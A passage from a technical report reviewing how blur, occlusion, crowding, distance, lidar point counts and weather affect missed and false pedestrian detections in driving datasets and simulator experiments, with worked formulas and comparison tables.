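A car taking a bend with a radius of about 14 m at 18 km/h turns at 20° (0.35 radians) per second. The blur is then 4.4 pixels, ten times as much. A child 0.3 m wide spans about 9 pixels at this distance, so the blur covers nearly half the child's width.

The ratio of turning blur to walking blur is ω · Z / v, which does not depend on the exposure or the lens. At these speeds, turning causes more blur than walking for anyone more than 4 m away. So the blur that matters here comes mainly from the vehicle's own movement, which a rotation sensor can measure even if the vehicle has not detected anybody. The estimate omits blur from vibration and from swinging arms and legs.

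### Crowding and occlusion

Bayzidi and colleagues introduced a crowdedness score that adds up how much the other pedestrians' bounding boxes overlap a given one. Each neighbour contributes

(overlap area / area of this box) × (area of smaller box / area of larger box)

The second factor reduces the contribution of people at very different distances, who only appear close together. Suppose a child's box has an area of 1,200 square pixels, and an adult's box, with an area of 2,700, covers half of it. The adult adds 0.5 × (1,200 / 2,700) ≈ 0.22 to the child's score. With enough neighbours, the total can exceed 1.

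The crowdedness score uses only bounding boxes, which do not show which pedestrian is in front. Two pedestrians with boxes of equal size add the same amount to each other's score, even if one is in full view and the other is mostly hidden. Vehicles do not count, so a parked car that hides half a child adds nothing to the child's score.

The occlusion ratio measures hiding directly:

occlusion ratio = 1 − visible area / full area

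Bayzidi and colleagues instead describe occlusion as the visible area compared with the full area. Smajić uses similar wording but then states that 0 means unoccluded and 1 means fully hidden. Readers of their graphs should check the axis direction first.

The difficulty is the full area, because no camera records the hidden part of a body. A simulator knows the complete shape and can compute the ratio exactly. For CityPersons, a dataset of real street images, Smajić had to estimate it. The estimate is a linear formula:

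0.114 + 0.719 × (share of empty rows) + 0.199 × (share of empty columns) + two small terms for the box area and the number of visible pixels

Here a row or column of the full-body box is empty if it contains no visible part of the pedestrian. Smajić fitted the formula to 3.3 million simulated pedestrians and tested it on another 830,000, where it was off by 0.096 on average. Smajić considers this error very acceptable but notes that nobody has checked the formula on other data.

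The coefficients suggest that the formula gives values that are far too low when something hides a person from the side. Suppose a child's box is 20 by 60 pixels. If a parked car hides the lower half, half the rows are empty and the formula gives 0.47, which is close to the truth. If a wall hides the left half, half the columns are empty and the formula gives only 0.21. It probably works well on average because cars and other low objects hide people from below more often than walls hide them from the side. A study that uses these estimates will class many people stepping out from behind a wall or van as lightly occluded.

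### Lidar counterparts

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and its nearest equivalent to size in pixels is the number of points on the object. If neighbouring pulses are α radians apart in both directions, an object of width W and height H at distance Z receives roughly

number of points ≈ W · H / (Z · α)²

Pulses 0.2° apart are spaced 14 cm apart at 40 m. At that distance, an adult 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall gets about 44 points, and a child 0.3 m wide and 1.1 m tall gets about 17. At 80 m, the numbers fall to 11 and 4. These are upper estimates because a body does not fill a rectangle. In labelled data, a tester counts the points inside the three-dimensional bounding box, which may include a few points from the road.

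Reflectivity, the share of light that a surface sends back, plays a role similar to brightness. For a matt surface wider than the laser beam, the returned signal is proportional to reflectivity divided by distance squared, so a coat that reflects 10% at 40 m returns as much as one that reflects 40% at 80 m. Most automotive lidars use near-infrared light, which some black fabrics reflect well, so a camera image is a poor guide to reflectivity. The sensor records intensity only for pulses that return, so the darkest surfaces may leave no points to measure, similar to the gaps that Zendel and colleagues found in KITTI's reference distances.

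### When each value is available

| Availability | Descriptors | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| From the image alone | brightness, contrast and edge strength of the whole image | the greyscale image |
| From the vehicle's own sensors | blur from turning | focal length, exposure time, rate of turn |
| Only with a label or a detection | pixel height, entropy, crowdedness, number of lidar points | a bounding box |
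| Only with a more detailed label | boundary edge strength, contrast to background, number of visible pixels | a mask of the object |
| Exactly only in simulation | occlusion ratio, fog intensity, strength of lens flare | the simulator's own records |

Distance falls between these groups. Lidar or a stereo camera can measure it without a human labeller, but a person or a program still has to decide which measurements belong to the pedestrian.

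For the last row, Bayzidi and colleagues used images from KI Absicherung, a German research project on safe AI for driving. Its simulator stores the amount of fog, lens flare and vignetting (darkening towards the corners) with each image. These values are exact but hard to transfer. Fog intensity, for example, runs from 0 to 1, whereas weather stations measure visibility in metres. Without a conversion between the two, a finding that recall drops above a fog intensity of 0.6 could not be written into an ODD.

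### Labelling with vision-language models

Labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to produce them with models that handle both images and text. Brightness and pixel height can be computed without such a model, so the groups are interested in properties that require some understanding of the image, such as whether a sign is legible or a person is partly hidden.

Ünal and colleagues report results by category for their 42 trigger conditions, which include reduced sign legibility. GPT-4o found 69% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and the smaller open model Molmo 26%. The researchers chose photographs that show each condition unambiguously, mostly in daylight, so recall on ordinary driving footage would probably be lower.

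In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) labelled individual pedestrians. They cut each one out of the image and assigned attributes using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. They then checked 60 examples per attribute by hand. The precision and recall in the table are for these labels, not for a detector's output. BDD100k and Cityscapes contain road scenes, and RailSem19 contains railway scenes.

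| Label (precision / recall) | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| Not blurred | 0.48 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.95 |
| Bright clothing | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.66 |
| Dark clothing | 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.89 |

On the two road datasets, CLIP labelled most bright clothing as dark. Its blur labels were reasonable on Cityscapes but poor on BDD100k, where fewer than half of the pedestrians it labelled as sharp were sharp. These results cover the easier cases, because the group had removed small pedestrians, partly on the grounds that neither CLIP nor people can label them reliably. CLIP dates from 2021, and a current model would probably do better.

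Wrong labels make a descriptor look less important than it is. It follows from the group's correction formula that

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap

where the gap is the difference in miss rate between, say, blurred and sharp pedestrians, and p and q are the precisions of the two labels. If the true gap were 20 percentage points, it would appear as about 12 points with the Cityscapes labels and only 4 with those for BDD100k. The formula assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always so.

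The correction was tested on photographs of celebrities, for which correct labels exist. An image classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women in hats. Using CLIP's labels gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. For beardless people in hats, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%. Corrected figures are therefore better for finding a weakness than for measuring its size.

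Marking the object in the image seems to help a model judge whether a description of it is true. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Apple asked a model whether a description such as "faces partially hidden by objects" was true. When they marked the face in question, eight of the ten highest-scoring examples were correct, compared with six when the model judged the whole image. A difference of two examples is weak evidence on its own.

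The form of the question made a larger difference. Zhang and colleagues computed a score from the probabilities the model gave to the answers "yes" and "no". On a subset of their benchmark, this score had an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when they prompted the model directly for a number. The score reflects the model's confidence that a face is partly hidden, so a face that is obviously 20% hidden could score higher than one that is 60% hidden in poor light. It can help a tester find occluded people in a large dataset but can't replace the occlusion ratio.

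## What labelled driving datasets show about missed and false detections

One way to compare descriptors is to run a detector on a labelled dataset, mark each road user as found or missed, and check which descriptors correlate with misses. However, pedestrians may also be farther away at night than by day, and a simple count of misses doesn't show whether darkness or distance mattered. The advantage of a dataset is that it can cover many descriptors and tens of thousands of objects, more than anyone could stage on a test track.

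Groups at the Technical University of Munich, Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt made three broad comparisons of this kind between 2020 and 2025. The detectors they used were common at the time but are old now, so the recall figures are a better guide to which objects are hard to detect than to how many a new vehicle would miss. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer detectors or worse weather.

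### Recall by size, occlusion, night and rain

*Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) tested three camera detectors dating from 2015 to 2017 (SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) on nuScenes. The car supplier Aptiv recorded this dataset in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, lidar and radar. After extra training on part of nuScenes, the detectors processed 36,000 other images with 126,000 labelled objects up to 50 m away. An object counted as found if a reported box had the right class, a confidence of at least 30% and an overlap of at least 0.5.

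Each object had 22 attributes. For each attribute, Ponn and colleagues grouped objects with similar values, using steps of 5 km/h for speed, for example, and computed the recall of every group with more than 100 objects. They then subtracted the lowest recall from the highest to get the attribute's range. If a detector found 80% of the objects in the best group and 40% in the worst, the range was 40 points.

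| Attribute | Level | SSD | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the box in pixels | object | 84 | 89 | 88 |
| Class, in detail (car, child, rigid bus) | object | 70 | 79 | 78 |
| Occlusion, in four steps | object | 38 | 48 | 41 |
| Share cut off by the image edge | object | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Distance | object | 29 | 30 | 37 |
| Orientation towards the camera | object | 20 | 18 | 18 |
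| Night | scene | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Rain | scene | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Ponn and colleagues list night and rain as "image-level" attributes because each applies to every object in an image, but in this report they are scene-level descriptors. None of the 22 attributes measures brightness, contrast or blur. The closest is a yes/no label for glare, which had a range of 1 to 4 points. However, the dataset contains no images with very strong glare. The study therefore provides evidence about objects and scenes, but hardly any about image-level descriptors.

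Recall was zero for the smallest boxes and rose to almost 90% for larger ones. The detectors needed an area of at least 200 to 400 pixels to find anything, which is a height of about 24 to 35 pixels for a figure three times as tall as it is wide. Recall fell again for objects so close that they filled the image. The detectors found adults about 10% more often than children, possibly in part because children are smaller.

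### How the number of groups affects the range

The 88-point range for box size and the 1-point range for rain are not directly comparable, because box size is divided into many groups and rain into only two. Dividing a continuous attribute into many groups isolates its extremes, while a yes/no label averages over everything in each group.

Suppose recall falls steadily from 90% next to the car to 50% at 50 m, with objects spread evenly in between. Ten bands of 5 m would give a range of 36 points, from 88% in the nearest band to 52% in the farthest. Two bands, divided at 25 m, would average 80% and 60%, a range of 20 points for the same detector and objects. On these assumptions, a "near or far" label would reduce the published range for distance from 29–37 points to about 16–21, not far above the 11–15 points for night.

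The gap between the best and worst groups also grows by chance as the number of groups increases. If the true recall is 60% everywhere, the measured recall for a group of 100 objects will typically be off by about 5 points. The expected gap between two such groups is 5.5 points, but between the best and worst of twenty it is 18. Most groups in the study were probably much larger, so chance can't explain a range of 88 points. But the groups contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated objects would, because nuScenes consists of 20-second scenes and Ponn and colleagues used one image per second from each camera. A hundred "objects" could be five people who stayed in view for a whole scene.

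The result for occlusion is much better supported than the one for distance. Occlusion has only four groups, yet its range is about two and a half to four times that of night. More groups don't always widen the range, since the hour of the day, from 10 to 19, has exactly the same range as the yes/no label for night.

The range also doesn't reflect how common each group is. The detectors found no animals, and this rare class alone lowers the bottom of the class range to zero.

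Ponn and colleagues also used a method that doesn't depend on the choice of groups. They trained a simple error model to predict from the attributes alone whether the detector would find an object. For RetinaNet, the error model was right for 83% of objects. They then computed Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the attributes. An attribute's share is how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the attributes can be added.

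For one pedestrian, the model started from an average of 0.63. The person was close and not cut off by the image edge, which raised the value, while the small box and the class "pedestrian" lowered it. The model ended at 0.60 and correctly predicted that RetinaNet would find the person. Across 1,000 random objects, occlusion and class made the largest average contributions and rain the smallest. The exact order is uncertain because the attributes overlap, but the number of groups does not explain this result.

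### Hard to see, or rare in training?

A detector may miss half-hidden people because too little of them is visible or because its training data contained too few such examples. The difference matters to anyone writing a specification, because more training data can address only the second cause.

Bayzidi and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They counted a factor as "performance limiting" only if detection got worse with it regardless of how often its values occurred in the training data. They trained six networks on synthetic images from KI Absicherung, then trained five of them further on CityPersons, the set of real street images. For each of their 21 factors, they plotted recall against the factor's value over a histogram of the training data. A factor met the criterion if recall fell at values with many training examples. For properties of the whole image, they also used the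 F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

Nine factors passed: occlusion, distance, height in pixels, crowdedness, fog, road wetness, and the edge strength of the image, the person's outline and the background. Occlusion had the strongest effect. Brightness and contrast did not pass, but Bayzidi and colleagues advise against rejecting such factors for good before balancing the training data and repeating the test.

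Smajić's thesis accepted 16 of the same 21 factors. The additional seven are entropy, the brightness of the person, truncation by the image edge, the shape of the bounding box, the number of visible pixels, the type of sky and the time of day. Both texts use nearly the same definition and rely on reading graphs by eye, so the difference between 9 and 16 factors is mostly due to judgment.

The thesis also gives approximate effect sizes. The losses in the table are in recall for object-level factors and in F1 score for the others.

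| Factor | Synthetic images | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion ratio | clear loss above 0.4, collapse above 0.9 | steady loss as the ratio rises |
| Outline, lowest tenth of edge strength | about 50% | about 50% |
| Background, lowest tenth of edge strength | clear loss | more than 30% |
| Crowdedness of 0.4 | more than 30% | no clear effect |
| Dense fog | more than 50% | no label |
| Low sun | about 10% | no label |
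| Wet road | almost 10% | no label |
| Brightness or contrast of the image | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Smajić did not apply the test for rarity consistently. Smajić rejected lens flare because the training data contained too few examples, but accepted bounding-box shape and rated its effect as high, despite naming the shortage of unusual shapes in the training data as the main problem. Occlusion doesn't fully pass the test either, because most people in the synthetic images are in full view. For nearly all of the reported networks, Smajić also removed people with an occlusion ratio above 0.95 from the training data, which probably contributed to the collapse at the highest occlusion ratios. The steady loss in CityPersons is better evidence, although the occlusion ratios there are estimates and the test set has only 500 images.

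The scoring may understate the effect of crowds. If two people's boxes overlapped by at least 60%, Smajić treated the person farther away as irrelevant to safety and did not count failing to detect them as a miss. That is defensible for a group standing together, since the car has to stop for the person in front anyway, but it excludes many of the people hidden behind other pedestrians.

Contrast still seems to matter, even though the measure of contrast to the background was rejected. That measure is zero even for a plain dark figure against a plain bright wall. The edge strength of the outline is closer to what people mean by contrast, and in both datasets the networks lost about half their performance where edge strength was lowest.

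The negative result for brightness also rests on limited data. CityPersons contains only daytime images, and the synthetic dataset's categories go no darker than a low sun, so neither can be used to test how detection changes when the whole image is as dark as it would be at night.

### Which part of the body is hidden

Newer work confirms that occlusion matters but suggests that its effect also depends on which part of the body is hidden, which a single ratio does not capture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares the miss rates of several pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons by which body joints are hidden. It reports that the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher for people with a hidden lower body, 12.2 points higher for a hidden upper body and 4.7 points higher for a hidden head. A typical case of a hidden lower body is a person behind a parked car, like the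 child in the earlier example.

This order may partly reflect area, since legs make up more of the body than the head does. But if the hidden part matters regardless of its area, a person hidden from the waist down and a person hidden on the left side can differ in how hard they are to detect, even if both have an occlusion ratio of 0.5. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were together, as when waiting at a crossing, and an occlusion ratio does not measure leg position.

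Occlusion is also correlated with distance. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), which uses the KITTI road scenes, a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were 16.9 m away on average, compared with 13.2 m for the visible ones. A difference of less than 4 m at such short range probably explains only a small part of the difference in miss rates.

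### What camera and lidar detectors miss

In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024, revised 2025), Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters tested three camera-based 3D detectors (FCOS3D, MonoDIS and SpatialDETR) and three lidar-based ones (Megvii, PointPillars and TransFusion-L) on the pedestrians in 150 nuScenes scenes. A detection counted if its centre was within 2 m horizontally of the labelled centre. The camera detectors found 52–57% of the pedestrians and the lidar detectors found 63–85%.

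Kuznietsov and colleagues ranked the descriptors by three measures with different weaknesses. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of pedestrians of whom the detector found one and missed the other. Leaving aside a correction for ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / number of pairs

where C counts the pairs in which the pedestrian with the higher value was the one found, and D counts the opposite cases. It shows whether a descriptor helps or hurts, but a relation that rises and then falls can average out to zero. Mutual information catches relations of any shape:

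I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the detector found a pedestrian, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the descriptor X is known. The measure doesn't show whether a descriptor makes detection more or less likely, and like Kendall's tau it considers one descriptor at a time. To study combinations of descriptors, they trained an error model and computed Shapley values, as Ponn and colleagues had done.

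By all three measures, distance, apparent size and occlusion matter most for the camera detectors, and weather, time and place matter little. Apparent size here means the angle a person spans as seen from the car, because height in pixels has no meaning for a lidar.

The lidar detectors depended more on a person's posture and speed, missing people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. Kuznietsov and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the number and strength of lidar reflections vary with posture. Another possible reason is that lidar detectors for nuScenes usually merge several successive scans, in which a moving person leaves a distinctive trail. A person waiting at the kerb is therefore harder for them to detect than distance alone would suggest.

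The measures don't always agree for lidar. Posture, speed and occlusion had high mutual information with PointPillars' misses but low Shapley values. The length of the pedestrian's box had the highest Shapley value. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that equally accurate error models can rely on different descriptors. Their ranking for cameras is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on a single error model.

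The scoring rule probably exaggerates how much distance affects camera detection. Lidar measures distance directly, but a camera detector has to estimate it from the image, and its error tends to grow with range. A tolerance of 2 m is 20% of the distance at 10 m but only 4% at 50 m. The detector may detect a distant pedestrian but place the box 3 m too far away, which counts as a miss.

A larger study with a newer camera detector found a similar pattern. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran StreamPETR, a camera detector from 2023, and TransFusion-L on 187,544 labelled objects of all classes in nuScenes. For each object they recorded whether both detectors, one or neither found it. Their figures give these miss rates:

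| Distance | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% |

The last row shows what the studies by Ponn and by Bayzidi leave out by stopping at 50 m. But these rates also depend on a strict rule used by Cao and colleagues, who required the boxes to overlap by more than 0.3 as seen from above. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 m across, an error of 0.4 m along the line of sight is enough to turn a detection into a miss. For a car 4.5 m long, the error can reach 2.4 m along the car's length before the detection counts as a miss. This may partly explain why both detectors missed 37% of pedestrians but only 23% of cars.

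Cao and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of the detectors would find an object, and the most important descriptor changed with the object's distance. Within 10 m it was the number of lidar points, from 10 to 30 m the object's class, from 30 to 50 m its volume, and beyond 50 m distance itself. Distance and the number of lidar points also had a joint effect in addition to their separate effects. Among objects more than 50 m away with fewer than 5 lidar points, 91% were missed by both detectors. A specification that sets a separate limit for each descriptor would not capture such combinations.

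They repeated the analysis with two weaker camera detectors, one of them FCOS3D, which Kuznietsov and colleagues had used. Better detectors found more objects, but the number of lidar points was still the leading descriptor at close range, and distance was still the leading descriptor beyond 50 m. This is some reassurance that the older studies are still useful for ranking descriptors, although even StreamPETR is three years old.

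### False detections

False detections are harder to study than misses because they don't match any labelled object. Ponn and colleagues could therefore compute only recall for each group, and Bayzidi and colleagues had the same problem with object-level factors. Bayzidi and colleagues and Smajić used the F1 score for fog and wet roads, which includes false detections but combines them with misses in a single number.

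Kuznietsov and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the reported box instead. For every detection, they recorded the distance, size and orientation the detector reported, along with the weather, time and place, and checked whether a real pedestrian was there. Between 69% and 73% of the camera detections and between 71% and 88% of the lidar detections were correct.

The camera detectors reported more non-existent pedestrians at greater distances and smaller apparent sizes. For the lidar detectors, the length of the reported box had the highest Shapley value. Because of the 2 m tolerance, a distant pedestrian whose box is 3 m out of place counts as both a miss and a false detection, so the same error can make distance look important in both analyses.

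Some of the weather results are probably coincidental. Wind direction and time of day had the greatest influence on the lidar detectors' false detections, as measured by mutual information. But the weather data stay constant within each scene, and there are only 150 scenes, so an unusual wind direction nearly identifies a particular street on a particular day. If that street had a row of posts that the detector misclassified as people, the wind would appear to predict the errors.

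Unlike a missed object, a false detection has a distance and size that are available to the vehicle while it is driving. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that their error model could be used to build a monitor that filters out false detections. Such a monitor could also discard real people who are far away and appear small, so a developer would have to check how much it lowers recall.

### Weather that the datasets lack

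The weak effect of weather in nuScenes proves little, because the dataset contains hardly any bad weather. Kuznietsov and colleagues looked up each scene in the records of the nearest weather station. Visibility was never below 6.3 km, whereas haze usually means less than 4 km and fog less than 0.5 km. Rain never exceeded 3.4 mm/h, near the lower end of the "moderate" band in PAS 1883, and the temperature never fell below 21.7 °C. A descriptor that varies so little is unlikely to show a strong correlation, even if its extreme values are dangerous.

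These limits come from the 150 scenes in their own test. Ponn and colleagues also used other scenes, but from the same recordings, and Kuznietsov and colleagues take the small effect of rain in both studies as a further sign that the rain was light. The two studies support the conclusion that light rain in a warm city makes little difference to these detectors. An ODD that allows rain up to 10 mm/h, like the one in the Capri trial, goes well beyond that evidence. In the synthetic images, which contain denser fog, the loss exceeded 50%.

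Real images of severe weather exist, but in smaller numbers. *FogDrive* (2026) lists several collections, including CADC, which has 7,000 frames of Canadian snow. Another, ACDC, has 4,006 camera images of fog, night, rain and snow, but only about 1,000 of them show fog. The largest on the list, Seeing Through Fog, has about 100,000 labels from roughly 10,000 km of driving.

*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) applied the Darmstadt method to heavy snow. The study tested how well five lidar detectors found cars in CADC and in WADS-3D, a new dataset from northern Michigan in which snowflakes account for up to 28% of all lidar points. The detectors did better in heavier snowfall. Yang and Bos attributed this to the number of lidar points on each car, which rose with the snowfall. In a separate study, they had found that a layer of snow makes a car bigger and scatters laser light back,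 whereas glossy paint would reflect it away.

In the error model for WADS-3D, the number of points on the car and its distance together accounted for 40–50% of the total importance, and the intensity of snowfall for less than 3%. Within snowy scenes, this appears to be strong support for object-level descriptors over weather labels. The datasets contain no clear-weather scenes, so they can show the difference between lighter and heavier snow but not between snow and clear weather. The study also covers only cars. Yang and Bos leave open whether pedestrians, who are smaller and don't collect snow in the same way, would benefit at all.

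Differences in scores between weather labels can also reflect where the images were recorded. TruckScenes is a dataset recorded from trucks, with labels for weather, lighting and type of area. *EviScope* (2026) reports one detector's scores for each label, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores ranged from 28 to 41 across weather labels. Some or all of this variation may be due to the type of road, because the rainy images come from a different mix of routes, and the detector scored 38 on motorways but only 22–25 in cities and freight terminals. Fog and snow had only 40 images each in the test set, too few for a score.

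In the same dataset, distance also matters to radar. *EviScope* reports the share of objects that returned no radar signal. Within any distance band, this share differed by at most 10 percentage points between weather or time-of-day labels, but for cars it differed by 57 points between distance bands. These figures describe the raw signal, not a detector's recall, and the comparison again favours distance because its values are more widely spread.

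A weather label also doesn't specify how much the weather affected the image. *RAF* (2026) therefore sorts the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset with a lot of bad weather, by the state of the camera image. The view was clear in 21 sequences, and snow, rain or fog obscured it completely in 9. The other 28 contain images that were only partly obscured. For nearly half of the sequences, then, even a description of the whole image would be wrong for some of the objects.

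Cao and colleagues left weather and lighting out of their analysis for a related reason. They argue that a label for the whole scene can't explain why the camera found one pedestrian in a rainy image and missed another. That is true, but rain could still make both pedestrians harder to find, and their study can't show whether it does.

Weather can interfere with detection even when it ranks low in an error model. Falling snow had almost no importance in the error model, yet when Yang and Bos removed the snowflakes from the WADS-3D scans, average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over all confidence cut-offs, rose by 6.7% on average. Weather can rank low because it acts through the object-level descriptors. Fog, for example, weakens a pedestrian's outline and reduces the number of lidar points on the body. Once an error model includes those two quantities, a label for fog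 adds little to the prediction, even if the fog caused the miss. To measure the effect of the fog itself, a tester has to change the fog and keep the pedestrian, the street and the camera the same.

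## Experiments that vary one condition at a time

In an experiment, the tester changes one condition and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a simulated child crosses the same street 100 times in clear air and 100 times in fog, and a detector finds the child in 90 of the clear runs and 60 of the foggy ones. The child, street and camera are identical, so the fog caused the 30-point loss. This is the fog's whole effect, including any part that comes from weakening the child's outline.

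Some conditions are hard to change alone. Moving a child from 40 m to 80 m away from the camera also halves the child's height in pixels. A tester could keep that height constant by doubling the focal length. None of the experiments below did this, so their results don't separate the effect of distance from that of apparent size.

Such an experiment also reveals little about conditions far from its starting point. If fog and dark clothing are harmless separately but dangerous together, a tester who starts from a clear day with bright clothing and changes only the weather or only the clothing will miss the danger.

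### Size, clothing and fog in a simulator

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple automatic braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system used YOLOv5s, a small model trained on everyday photographs, to detect objects in camera images, and its controller braked when the model reported a pedestrian with enough confidence.

| What varied | Runs | Result |
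|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian type, clothing, direction and place, all together | 25 | unreliable for adults and children |
| Adult or child | not stated | adults fairly stable; children consistently below the confidence needed for braking |
| Short or long distance, crossing from left or right | 15 per combination, for adults and for children | failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 with adults, 15 with children | adults mostly detected, but late braking in at least one case with bright clothing; children unreliable |
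| 50% fog | 5 with adults, 5 with children | children always missed; adults sometimes detected late |

Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures by hand into three patterns: children being too small, pedestrians standing out too little from their surroundings, and fog reducing visibility. They put the failure at short distance in the second pattern because they suspected a cluttered background, but the car also had less time to brake. Their main measure was whether the car stopped, which doesn't distinguish late detection from too little room to stop.

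In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), each CARLA run used one type of pedestrian throughout the town and one kind of weather. Detection got worse as the fog thickened. The clearest result was that detection was always worse for children, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The result for skin tone is weak evidence because almost all of CARLA's pedestrians are fully clothed and show only their faces and hands.

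The detector already missed children in clear weather, so missing them in fog doesn't show that fog affected detection. Only the five runs with adults can help show whether it did.

Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of simulated children reduced the share of runs in which the car hit a child from 100% to 0% in clear weather, and raised the rate of successful braking in 50% fog from 0% to 100%. Retraining on only 50 examples had almost no effect. The images therefore contained enough information to detect a child even in fog, but the original detector had not learned to use it. So most of the size and fog failures came from gaps in the training data, a cause that Bayzidi and colleagues had tried to rule out by reading graphs.

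Another repair left the detector unchanged but made the car begin to brake gently at a detector confidence of 30% and brake fully above 85%. This reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs, so the detector had often responded to the child, but too weakly to trigger the original controller. Bennaceur and colleagues give no figure for any extra unnecessary braking.

They also tried a larger detector, which was more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short distance. They blame the detector's processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image. That explanation seems unlikely, since a car at 50 km/h covers only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

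### Weather and obstruction in combination

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covered combinations as well. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They gave cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction three values each, and combined them with four views of the sign:

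3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios

Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point would have taken only 14 scenarios. Five detectors processed the images. A scenario counted as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 while the car still had room to stop, and then remained at or above that level.

Fog and a low sun had the largest effects. The confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, fell steadily as fog density rose from 0 to 67%, whether or not something obstructed the sign. Obstruction delayed recognition, and results were worst when it was combined with bad weather. The nuScenes recordings contained no fog, so the studies that used them could not have found its effect.

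However, the four views do not form a consistent scale of occlusion. An ambulance hides a little of the sign in one view and more of it in another. In the view labelled "high", a fire engine stands behind the sign and camouflages it, which is a problem of contrast with the background. The occlusion ratio in that view could be zero.

Vassilev and colleagues also show how weather can matter without affecting the image at all. Their formula for the stopping distance in metres is

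stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 48 km/h and a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). On the wet road, the detector has to recognise the sign at twice the distance, where it is half as tall in the image. A specification in pixels therefore still needs the road condition. The simulated scenarios used the dry distance throughout, so they understate the danger of rain.

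### Altering the image instead of the scene

An easier method is to add noise, blur or artificial fog to an existing image. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of alteration from the literature and kept 32. They applied each at five strengths, with the strongest just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene.

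They tested two driver-assistance systems. At the component level, they tested SegFormer, a network that assigns each pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. They measured its accuracy by the overlap between predicted and true regions (intersection over union), averaged over the classes. At the system level, they tested DAVE-2, a network that steers and accelerates directly from the camera image. It drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each success rate in the table covers 50 drives, one on each of ten roads at each of five strengths.

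| Alteration | Closest real condition | SegFormer overlap: average / worst strength | DAVE-2 success: Udacity / Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.66 | 100% / 100% |
| Impulse noise | electronic noise | 0.41 / 0.21 | 96% / 100% |
| Defocus blur | lens out of focus | 0.57 / 0.47 | 96% / 100% |
| Motion blur | movement during exposure | 0.63 / 0.58 | 84% / 94% |
| Fog | fog | 0.56 / 0.29 | 54% / 90% |
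| Snow | snowfall | 0.64 / 0.56 | 30% / 96% |
| Brightness | change in lighting | 0.66 / 0.65 | 92% / 96% |
| Contrast | harsh lighting | 0.66 / 0.65 | 90% / 52% |
| Splatter | dirt on the lens | 0.65 / 0.64 | 58% / 66% |
| Blending two image regions | none | 0.41 / 0.20 | 54% / 90% |
| False colour | none | 0.50 / 0.34 | 24% / 82% |

The component-level results are a poor guide to the system-level ones. Impulse noise was among the worst alterations for SegFormer, yet DAVE-2 had almost no failures with it. Snow barely affected SegFormer but made DAVE-2 fail on 70% of its drives in Udacity. SegFormer is not part of DAVE-2, and the two networks do different jobs and had different training images, so this comparison doesn't show that good perception fails to produce good driving. Even the same driving network gave very different results in the two simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues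 attribute to how the simulators model the car's movement.

Many of the alterations, such as swapping an image's colour channels or drawing black zigzag lines across it, do not resemble anything a driver would meet. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept this, but note that some resemble rare conditions like extreme lighting or a partly covered camera. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods that includes comments from industry, practitioners questioned whether pixel-level alterations optimised to cause driving errors are physically meaningful.

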